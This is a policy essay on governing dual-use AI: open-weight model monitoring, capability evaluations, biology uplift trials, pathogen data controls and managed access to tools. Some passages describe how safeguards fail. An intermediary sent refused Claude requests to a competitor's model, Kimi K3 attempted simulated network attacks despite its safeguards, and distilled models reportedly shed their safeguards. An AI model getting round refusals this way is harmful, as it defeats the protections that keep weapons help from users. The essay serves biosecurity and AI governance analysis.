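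The National Research Council's committee made a similar point about genome files in 2004. Unlike a genome file, though, a model can pick out the relevant facts from a large literature and help a user understand them, so releasing one may increase the uplift from papers that have been public for decades.

Governments have some leverage because open models need hardware to run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte and notes that running such a model takes a small cluster of specialised chips. NTIA thought that larger models were more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request has a better chance of working.

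### Collect, evaluate, act

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden had asked for advice on open weights. After reading 332 public comments and holding two public events, NTIA compared three policies: restricting weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and divided the work into three steps.

The government would first collect evidence by encouraging or requiring audits of advanced models, including closed ones, and studying how people use them. For each risk, however unlikely, officials would keep a file with at least one indicator, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. The most valuable indicators would give early warning, because harm from open models is difficult to undo. Closed models can provide that warning, since open ones tend to gain the same abilities later.

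Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also estimate what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway," the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. A restriction works best if it is imposed during that period.

If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government would act. It could ban a model's release, allow access only through the developer's servers, or limit the weights to vetted researchers. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and control physical materials or access to dangerous datasets. Others later developed this approach into a proposal about training data.

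NTIA illustrated the procedure with the risk that AI enables more people to make a weapon. Its two indicators were how much education a person would need to succeed with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
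| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light legal burden | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

Each cell lists what an agency might restrict. "Models" covers access to closed models as well as open weights, and "fine-tuning" means controls on how customers retrain closed models with sensitive data. The grid was only an example, but it shows that restricting the model isn't always the best response. If a doctorate is still necessary and suppliers are unregulated, the grid suggests controlling the materials.

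If an agency's evidence points to a particular cell in the grid, the agency only has to consider the options there, so crossing a threshold does not trigger a restriction. The grid also does not specify how many hobbyists would have to succeed, or in what kind of test, before the agency treated a weapon as within hobbyists' reach. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

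It was also hard to choose which models to watch. The 2023 order defined them partly by size, as having at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly the same as weights). But NTIA pointed out that a newer Meta model with 8 billion parameters already outperformed an older one with 70 billion on several tests, and that some biological design tools were far smaller than either.

### Why NTIA advised no restriction in 2024

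NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. Open models had to create more of it than closed models did. Advanced AI had to create more of it than search engines, smaller models and other technologies did. And future open models had to add to the risk from open models already available.

In 2024 the agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Most research concerned existing models, which reveals little about future ones. A ban would have prevented some of the research needed to settle the question and might have driven investment and talent to other countries. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

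This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but if each model adds only a little to the one before, every release can pass the third comparison while the total uplift becomes large. NTIA did warn that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. A reviewer could catch gradual growth by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2024.

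The agency identified a second problem itself: the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous models were out.

### What became of the plan

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, six months after the report appeared. That July the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which included a section on encouraging open-weight AI. According to FedScoop (2025), the plan argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. This is close to the policy of promoting openness that NTIA had considered but not chosen. However, the plan kept some monitoring. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, it called for more evaluation of AI in general and for testing advanced models for national security risks.

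Testing is the part of NTIA's proposal that has come closest to happening. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has examined several Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model up to that point, though still behind the leading American models.

CAISI (2026) then estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because the centre chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public tests, which are harder for a developer to train for.

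This is a rough measurement of NTIA's runway, and the gap between models varies by subject. DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32% of difficult hacking problems, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On two sets of science questions, it scored 74% and 90%, compared with 79% and 96% for GPT-5.5. The runway for a hazard that depends mainly on scientific knowledge could therefore be much shorter than eight months. None of these tests measures how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

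In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, on hacking tasks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for the previous leading open model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the attack once in ten attempts, though the simulated network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

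The two institutes published these results on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. That left officials four days to act on the warning, with no published threshold linking the results to a specific response.

The federal government now intervenes much more in closed models. After Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme to test advanced models before release. In July, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

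The testing programme leaves out American open-weight models. The White House told companies on 4 August that the programme would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency that cites American media. The White House might add open models later if their capabilities jumped. It does not plan to publish the rules. The Japanese trade site クラウド Watch called the exclusion a strange place to draw the line in the headline of *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026).

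The exemption has some logic, because tests of the leading closed models can give early warning about open ones. But it means the government does not check open models, whose developers, unlike those of closed models, cannot correct a mistake after release.

Congress has not filled the gap. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would give CAISI $100 million a year and require developers to publish safety plans and have independent auditors check their precautions. None of the catastrophic-risk provisions that Bullock lists would restrict the release of model weights. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development.

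### Trials with and without AI

To use a grid like NTIA's, officials would have to know who can succeed with a model's help, which tests of the model alone don't measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends trials that compare people using ordinary tools such as search engines, people using AI, and the AI working alone. Dividing the score of the people with AI by the score of those without it gives an uplift ratio, so a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with AI. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has created a new capability.

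They also recommend making trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Vaccaro and colleagues found existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta inadequate by this standard, with too few participants and missing control groups.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of its Claude Opus 4 model shows the problem with small samples. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, but each group had about eight to ten people. A good plan also does not show that its author could carry it out.

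Two larger trials appeared in early 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the process of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

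This is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it leaves open whether they gave a modest benefit or none. So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that the trial had little power to detect a difference in its main outcome.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Those with models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so better-trained users might have gained even more.

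The contrast between the two trials fits the view that practical skill remains a barrier after AI has supplied the knowledge. But both trials tested models that are now old. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro as roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so anyone can now download a model about as capable overall as the closed models of that summer. The laboratory trial suggests that access to such a model alone has not put virus production within most novices' reach. It does not show what the closed models of late 2026 can do, or what open models might do in 2027.

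Trials take months, and developers release new models more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how test scores relate to uplift, then estimating each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would repeat the human trial as a spot check or when the estimate reached a worrying level. Spot checks matter because, in the results above, AI gave a large advantage on computer-based problems but at most a modest one in the laboratory.

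### Anthropic's five cases

A company's records can show what people try to do with its AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development.

| Work | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Edited research documents | Blocked a grant application |
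| Planning of bird flu experiments | Helped with study design and data analysis | Confined the researcher to weaker models |
| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted the application in about an hour | Allowed the work |
| Atlas of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Helped develop both | Allowed most of the work |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Helped with the research and progress reports | Allowed most of the work |

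In the last three cases the safeguards mostly worked as intended. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known mass-casualty weapons, but these users were specialists doing research that could also lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably judge a scientist's intent from a request, and that the company should give its most advanced biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

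Experts disagreed about how alarming the cases were. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quoted Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens were existing public health threats, military institutes also do defensive research, and scientists in blocked countries may just want the best tools. Koblentz's reading is closer to the published evidence, since Anthropic does not assert that anyone intended harm.

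The cases are also weak evidence of uplift because Anthropic chose them, withheld identifying details and estimated Claude's contribution itself, with no comparison group. It judged that Claude had given the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help.

These cases are more informative about restriction. In the chikungunya case, the researchers reached Claude through an intermediary that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer had it send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. It is unknown whether the competitor's model gave useful answers.

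Anthropic could investigate because the requests had passed through its servers. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, the developer gets no record of the requests, so a monitoring plan based on company reports would miss the use of open models. Even for closed models, the reports are voluntary. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins pointed out that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks.

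### Openness or restriction

The case for keeping models open is that many people already benefit from them. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Academics and small firms can adapt models they could not afford to train, and safety researchers can study the weights directly. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, though they found little direct evidence of the economic value of advanced open models. Nobody has yet documented a catastrophe that depended on open weights, and the best laboratory trial found no clear advantage for novices. Restricting open models would certainly take away some of these benefits, and the probability of the harm it is meant to prevent is unknown.

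Supporters of restriction reply that waiting for clear evidence means waiting until the weights are public. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Governments might not recognise the point of no return until they had passed it. Barnett therefore recommends preserving the ability to restrain AI even if restraint is not justified today. Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as proof of safety.

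Probability counts for little in this argument, as it did in Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article. But researchers can measure how much a model helps a novice, while Warren had no way to measure how much the article would help a weapons programme. The disagreement is largely about whether researchers will have such measurements in time, and who should bear the burden of proof. NTIA would allow release until the evidence showed that the risks outweighed the benefits. Özcan and colleagues would require developers of advanced models to show first that the risks were manageable, and to widen access in stages as they did so.

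Staged release seems better suited to models that are more capable than every open model, because a delay of a few months is a small inconvenience to users compared with an error that nobody can reverse. It makes less sense for a model that only matches what people can already download.

### Whether one country's limits would work

NTIA recognised that if other countries kept releasing comparable models, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. That is now the case, since the best open-weight models are Chinese.

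Suppose a closed American model crosses a biological threshold in January, and the government immediately bans American developers from releasing weights with the same capability. If CAISI's eight-month estimate holds, a Chinese developer could release an equivalent model around September. The ban would then delay public access by eight months at most, and not at all if no American company had been about to release such a model.

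The gap also depends on how well American companies protect their closed models. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of covertly using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice it calls illicit distillation. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers had little to do with either subject, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. If the argument is correct, though, American capabilities could still reach the public through distillation even if the US banned the release of American weights.

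The US government could try to restrict Chinese models directly. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By October 2026 it had not listed them, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November officials were discussing a milder measure, requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. A Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), gave the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. These measures might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese technology, but they would hardly affect an attacker, who can download the weights and has no reason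 to disclose it.

An agreement with China would reach further than US action alone. Barnett argues that lasting restraint needs international verification, because a country that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals. This concern applies less to a limit on publishing weights, since companies could still develop their most capable models and sell access to them. Both governments would also have reason to prevent the publication of a model that helps people make pathogens, since an epidemic could easily spread to either country. But neither could recall a model already released, and a third country could still publish such a model.

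Without an agreement, a threshold based on closed models is still useful as a warning. Eight months is enough time to tighten checks on DNA orders or repair vulnerable software, and those defences work whichever country's model an attacker uses. NTIA expected that in many cases the most effective measures would not involve the weights. For its plan to work as a warning, agencies would have to agree on those measures before a closed model reached the threshold, so that they could spend the eight months carrying them out.

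## The proposal to restrict pathogen data used to train AI

Nobody can recall an open AI model after people have downloaded it, but governments could limit what later models learn by controlling their training data. The main proposal of this kind concerns biological AI models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use these models to develop medicines and vaccines, but a model that has learned enough about viruses might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

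*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed limiting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost all other data open. It built on a statement by more than 100 researchers who wanted to prevent the use of AI for bioweapons. Four of the article's authors had signed the statement, including Michael Imperiale, who had taken part in the 2012 decision on the bird flu papers. A second paper from the same month, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes the system in detail.

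### The five levels

The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, according to what an AI model could learn from them. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. Each BDL keeps the safeguards of the one below and adds more.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
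| BDL-1 | What the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms generally look like | Users with managed access | Access logs, download limits and checks for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with verified identities | Physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
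| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose | A secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Users who pass advance screening | The same environment with stricter identity checks |

The upper levels mostly cover functional data, which connect a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues expect these data to matter most because cells and bodies are so complex that it is hard to tell from a genome alone how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. Unlike older rules based on lists of agents, these levels depend on what a scientist measures as well as which microbe they study.

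At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system instead of downloading the data, and the operators would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already does this for health records in England. A model trained on the data could itself be dangerous, so the proposal would also bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

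Some of the safeguards need more work. The hidden marks that would identify the source of a leak are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. The proposal also aims to let researchers analyse sensitive data without anyone, even the system's administrators, seeing the data, but it acknowledges that a lasting way to do this may be very difficult or impossible to achieve.

### Who would classify the data

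Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. If a university laboratory planned to measure how changes in a human virus affect vaccine protection, the lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, probably as BDL-3, and ideally with a simple tool supplied by the board. A university or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the more worrying kinds of experiment. A scientist who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body.

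The proposal includes deadlines and appeals because scientists have waited months for the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data, and have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral board because NIH has often overseen research it funds. Their rules would also apply to privately funded scientists, most of whom are not covered by the White House's 2026 policy on high-risk biology.

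Classifying data before an experiment avoids part of the problem that the Australian mouse study exposed. Scientists may not foresee a result, but they usually know what the experiment will measure, which is enough to recognise BDL-3 data. They cannot recognise BDL-4 data this way, because that classification depends on whether a variant turns out to be worse than the natural virus. A laboratory could therefore find that it had been keeping BDL-4 data under weaker safeguards.

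The proposal's definitions are also vague by its own standard. It criticises earlier policies for asking scientists whether an outcome was "reasonably anticipated," yet uses the same phrase to define all four restricted levels. It describes the levels as preliminary and leaves the board to translate them into specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

The board would revisit the rules regularly, though the detailed proposal sets no interval. Experiments that add or remove a dataset and measure the effect on a model's abilities could provide evidence to justify a change. Some models already predict from a virus's genetic sequence alone how well it will thrive. Under the proposal, the levels will have to be redrawn if sequences alone turn out to be enough for the most worrying abilities.

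NIH could act before Congress does by making compliance a condition of its grants. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed both this option and a mandatory federal system. A mandatory system would limit what private scientists may publish, so it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The government would have a stronger defense than it had for restricting bomb manuals, because newly created data would not already be available in encyclopedias.

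### Data already public

The proposal covers only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, thinks trying to remove existing pathogen data would probably be futile and could harm research and public health. Yassif adds that most of the data needed to train future biological models do not exist yet, so controls on new data could still make a large difference.

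The effect of restricting data depends on its level. Scientists have already published so many viral sequences that restricting new ones under BDL-1 might deny a developer very little, unless the virus is unlike any known. Functional measurements require expensive experiments and are probably scarcer, so restricting them should have more effect.

The detailed proposal does not specify whether a compilation of old data would count as new data. Someone could use AI to gather measurements scattered across old papers into a single training set, which might be far more useful than the papers themselves.

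Because existing data are exempt, the board's regular revisions also would not replace a ten-year review. The board would not reassess the viral data now in public databases, however useful they became to an attacker. Its rules would only slow the growth of the material a later review would have to consider.

### What models lose without viral data

The case for these controls depends on whether models that lack viral data are much less capable with viruses. The developers of two models have withheld such data voluntarily. One is ESM3, which generates proteins and whose developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of the version they released openly. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations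 in viral proteins, but barely changed its predictions for other proteins.

The developers of the other model, Evo 2, trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across all forms of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that Evo 2 was worse both at modelling the genomes of human viruses and at making predictions about them. This evidence is less clear than that from ESM3 because, as Maiwald and colleagues note, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with the missing data.

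Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, ran a more controlled test. They trained models of an older design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full dataset and others on versions without viral proteins. One task was to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. The researchers scored each ranking against laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none.

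Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average score on 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124 but made almost no difference on non-viral proteins. This drop grew with the size of the model. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral score rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 without viral proteins. The restricted models got about 36% of the improvement seen with the full data (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%).

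If this trend continues, withholding data will have a larger effect on future models. But the loss is an average, and it varied greatly between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and at the largest size the researchers were confident of a loss only for that family. For the family that includes influenza, the score fell by just 0.018. A policy meant to prevent pandemics can't rely on an effect found mainly in one family.

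The experiments also do not test the proposal's central assumption. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, like Maiwald and colleagues, withheld sequences or proteins, most of which would belong in BDL-1, whereas the strictest controls would apply to functional measurements. Researchers could test those stricter levels by training the same model with and without a functional dataset. Even a clear result would apply only to computer predictions, and trials of AI help for novices suggest that laboratory skill remains a separate barrier.

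Later training can restore some of the capability that a developer has withheld, which is one reason to control data at the source instead of relying on each developer's choices. Developers also lack guidance on which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, an author of both papers on the data levels, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that some developers make their best guess.

Pannu also said that the concern was not about ordinary chatbots, but the distinction between chatbots and biological models has since become less clear. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave general-purpose models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and had them predict the next amino acid in the chain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison. This does not show how much Claude knows about viruses, but it suggests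 that rules written only for specialised biological models would miss some important developers. Controls on data would avoid that gap because they apply to training any kind of model.

### The COVID-19 objection

An academic at the University of Virginia raised the most concrete objection to the data levels in a blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The academic thinks much of this research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

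Both papers on the data levels make an exception for outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. In the *Science* version, expert panels could grant the exception. The academic replies that such a panel would have had to decide in January 2020, when nobody knew how far COVID-19 would spread, and that it might not have met by then. A modest delay could have held up vaccines, diagnostic tests and the forecasts that governments relied on.

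Approved researchers could still use restricted data, so an established vaccine company might have obtained clearance long before the outbreak. The delay would mainly have affected people who had never needed such data before, and nobody could have identified them in advance.

A government could avoid most of the delay to research by reversing the default, so that data on a newly identified human disease stayed open until the board decided otherwise. A slow committee would then delay only the restriction. But nobody could withdraw the data when the outbreak ended. Much of the functional research on the COVID-19 virus is now permanently public, and with each new outbreak, more of the material that the upper levels are supposed to protect would become public too.

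Controls also slow research between emergencies. Michelman (2026) reported in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* that researchers had begun looking for ways around stricter requirements for human genetic data. Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, ran into the requirements in 2025 while trying to download data from a large study of children's brains. Those rules protect highly sensitive personal data, but secure environments for pathogen data would impose similar burdens. To help small laboratories comply, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs.

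### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

Someone must also decide who may use a trained model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote for NTI, addresses this question, drawing on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts and on a workshop in September 2025.

The proposal assigns each tool to one of four risk levels. At every level above the lowest, it allows lighter checks for people who use a tool through the developer's servers than for those who get the full model, because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep the safeguards in place.

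| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs new versions of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
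| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Such users with a specific project | Such users with a reason to need it |

To get the full version of a level 2 tool, a user would supply a working email address or phone number and show a connection to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, the developer might also hold a video call or check a government identity document, and look for evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer would also verify the project, perhaps by checking the grant or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

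Even the level 2 checks would change current practice, because developers usually release general models of proteins and genomes to everyone. In an earlier post, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the Virginia academic doubted that many university laboratories would adopt the framework. Promotion committees have only recently begun to value open-source software, and most would not count a restricted release as an achievement. Hosting a tool also costs money for as long as people use it. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that laboratories with few resources or high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even simple checks, and recommend shared platforms that would maintain them for many developers.

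The checks could also exclude people with good reasons to use a tool. Measures of legitimacy tend to favour researchers at rich, established institutions, and several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees asked for flexibility towards those in poorer countries. Access through servers helps these researchers because they need less expertise and no powerful computer.

AI may also weaken such controls. Muthupandiyan (2026) warns in *ReproBAIT* that restricting access to biological tools may achieve less if coding agents can rebuild them from published information.

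### The data held by IBBIS

A tiered system already exists for data from a 2025 study of DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to detect dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that the software missed. They worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to develop and distribute fixes, and published the study in *Science* only after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

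Full publication would have let other scientists check and extend the work, but it might also have helped someone get past the screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to release. The researchers decided to place the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

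A scientist who wants the material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews the request. The material comes in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material they will receive and includes a promise not to disclose it.

This arrangement provides much of what the 2012 WHO meeting on the bird flu papers found missing, because Microsoft and IBBIS had already decided who would approve users when the paper appeared. Their problem was also easier, because DNA companies could update their software within months, while nobody could protect the world's population from a new influenza virus that quickly.

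The arrangement's performance is harder to judge than its design because Microsoft does not report how many requests the committee has approved or refused, or how long applicants wait. Those figures would show whether independent scientists can check the study in practice, and IBBIS could publish them without revealing anything dangerous.

### Approving users and lifting restrictions

Under NTI's framework, the developer or a platform that hosts the tool decides who gets access. The developer usually sets the risk level too. Developers know their own tools, but a developer that wants many users has a reason to choose a low level. At IBBIS, a committee decides who gets access instead of the people who wrote the study, although Microsoft pays for the programme through an endowment.

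Bloomfield and colleagues say more about who would classify data than about who would approve each user. Researchers and their institutions would sign access agreements with the secure environments, which could refuse dangerous projects. Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed response times and a neutral body to hear appeals against the government's decisions. Microsoft does not mention an appeal for applicants whom IBBIS turns down.

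IBBIS can release the material when the risk has subsided, but Microsoft does not define how to tell when that has happened. One possible indicator is the share of redesigned sequences that current screening software still misses. If that share stayed close to zero at every major DNA company, the withheld data would be of little use to an attacker. An average across companies would be a poor guide, because a single company with weak screening could keep the risk high even if all the others had fixed the problem.

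Carter and Butchello ask developers and biosecurity experts to revise the guidance on risk levels as technology changes. In practice, a developer could move a tool from level 4 to level 1, but the reverse move would achieve little once people had copies of the tool.

A restriction can also last longer than the organisation that manages it. Microsoft intends its endowment to fund the IBBIS programme permanently, and the arrangement allows another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Without a successor, scientists could lose access to the data even after the reason for the restriction no longer applied.

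## The encryption weaknesses that AI companies withheld in 2026

Microsoft published its study of DNA screening once suppliers had updated their software, which took months. In 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. Encryption takes much longer to replace than screening software. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and kept their methods secret. By early December the public knew that the weaknesses existed, but not which systems they affected or how serious they were.

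The affected encryption methods are public, and anyone can study them for flaws. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed." The companies found them while testing unreleased AI models. Better tools had therefore made old public information more dangerous, which is the kind of change reviewers would look for in a periodic review.

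### The lattice results and the withheld weaknesses

Most encryption on the internet relies on RSA or elliptic curves, two families of methods based on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve these problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, has therefore issued post-quantum standards to replace them. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

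On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices. The main one describes a quantum attack on the kind of problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Reviery's blog post *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026) quotes the paper's conclusion that the attack is "not practical" at the sizes those standards use. According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), the other three papers increased confidence in a slower kind of lattice encryption.

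The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld are in encryption that people use now. The companies wrote that these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

For several days outsiders could not tell the two apart. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, issued a warning. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked it to the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that the connection was unclear and noted that the NSA had not changed its advice on the lattice standards. The confusion could have done harm, because someone who thought the warning was about lattices might have delayed adopting the methods the NSA was recommending. The companies did not rule out that interpretation until three days later.

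### Who knew, and when

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between AI companies and the Trump administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause the work, and some feared that China might steal it.

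Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, gives approximate dates for the pauses. One source said Anthropic's work had been paused since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI also stopped. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public could learn |
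|---|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies tell officials about their progress | Nothing |
| October and November | Companies pause AI research on cryptography | Nothing |
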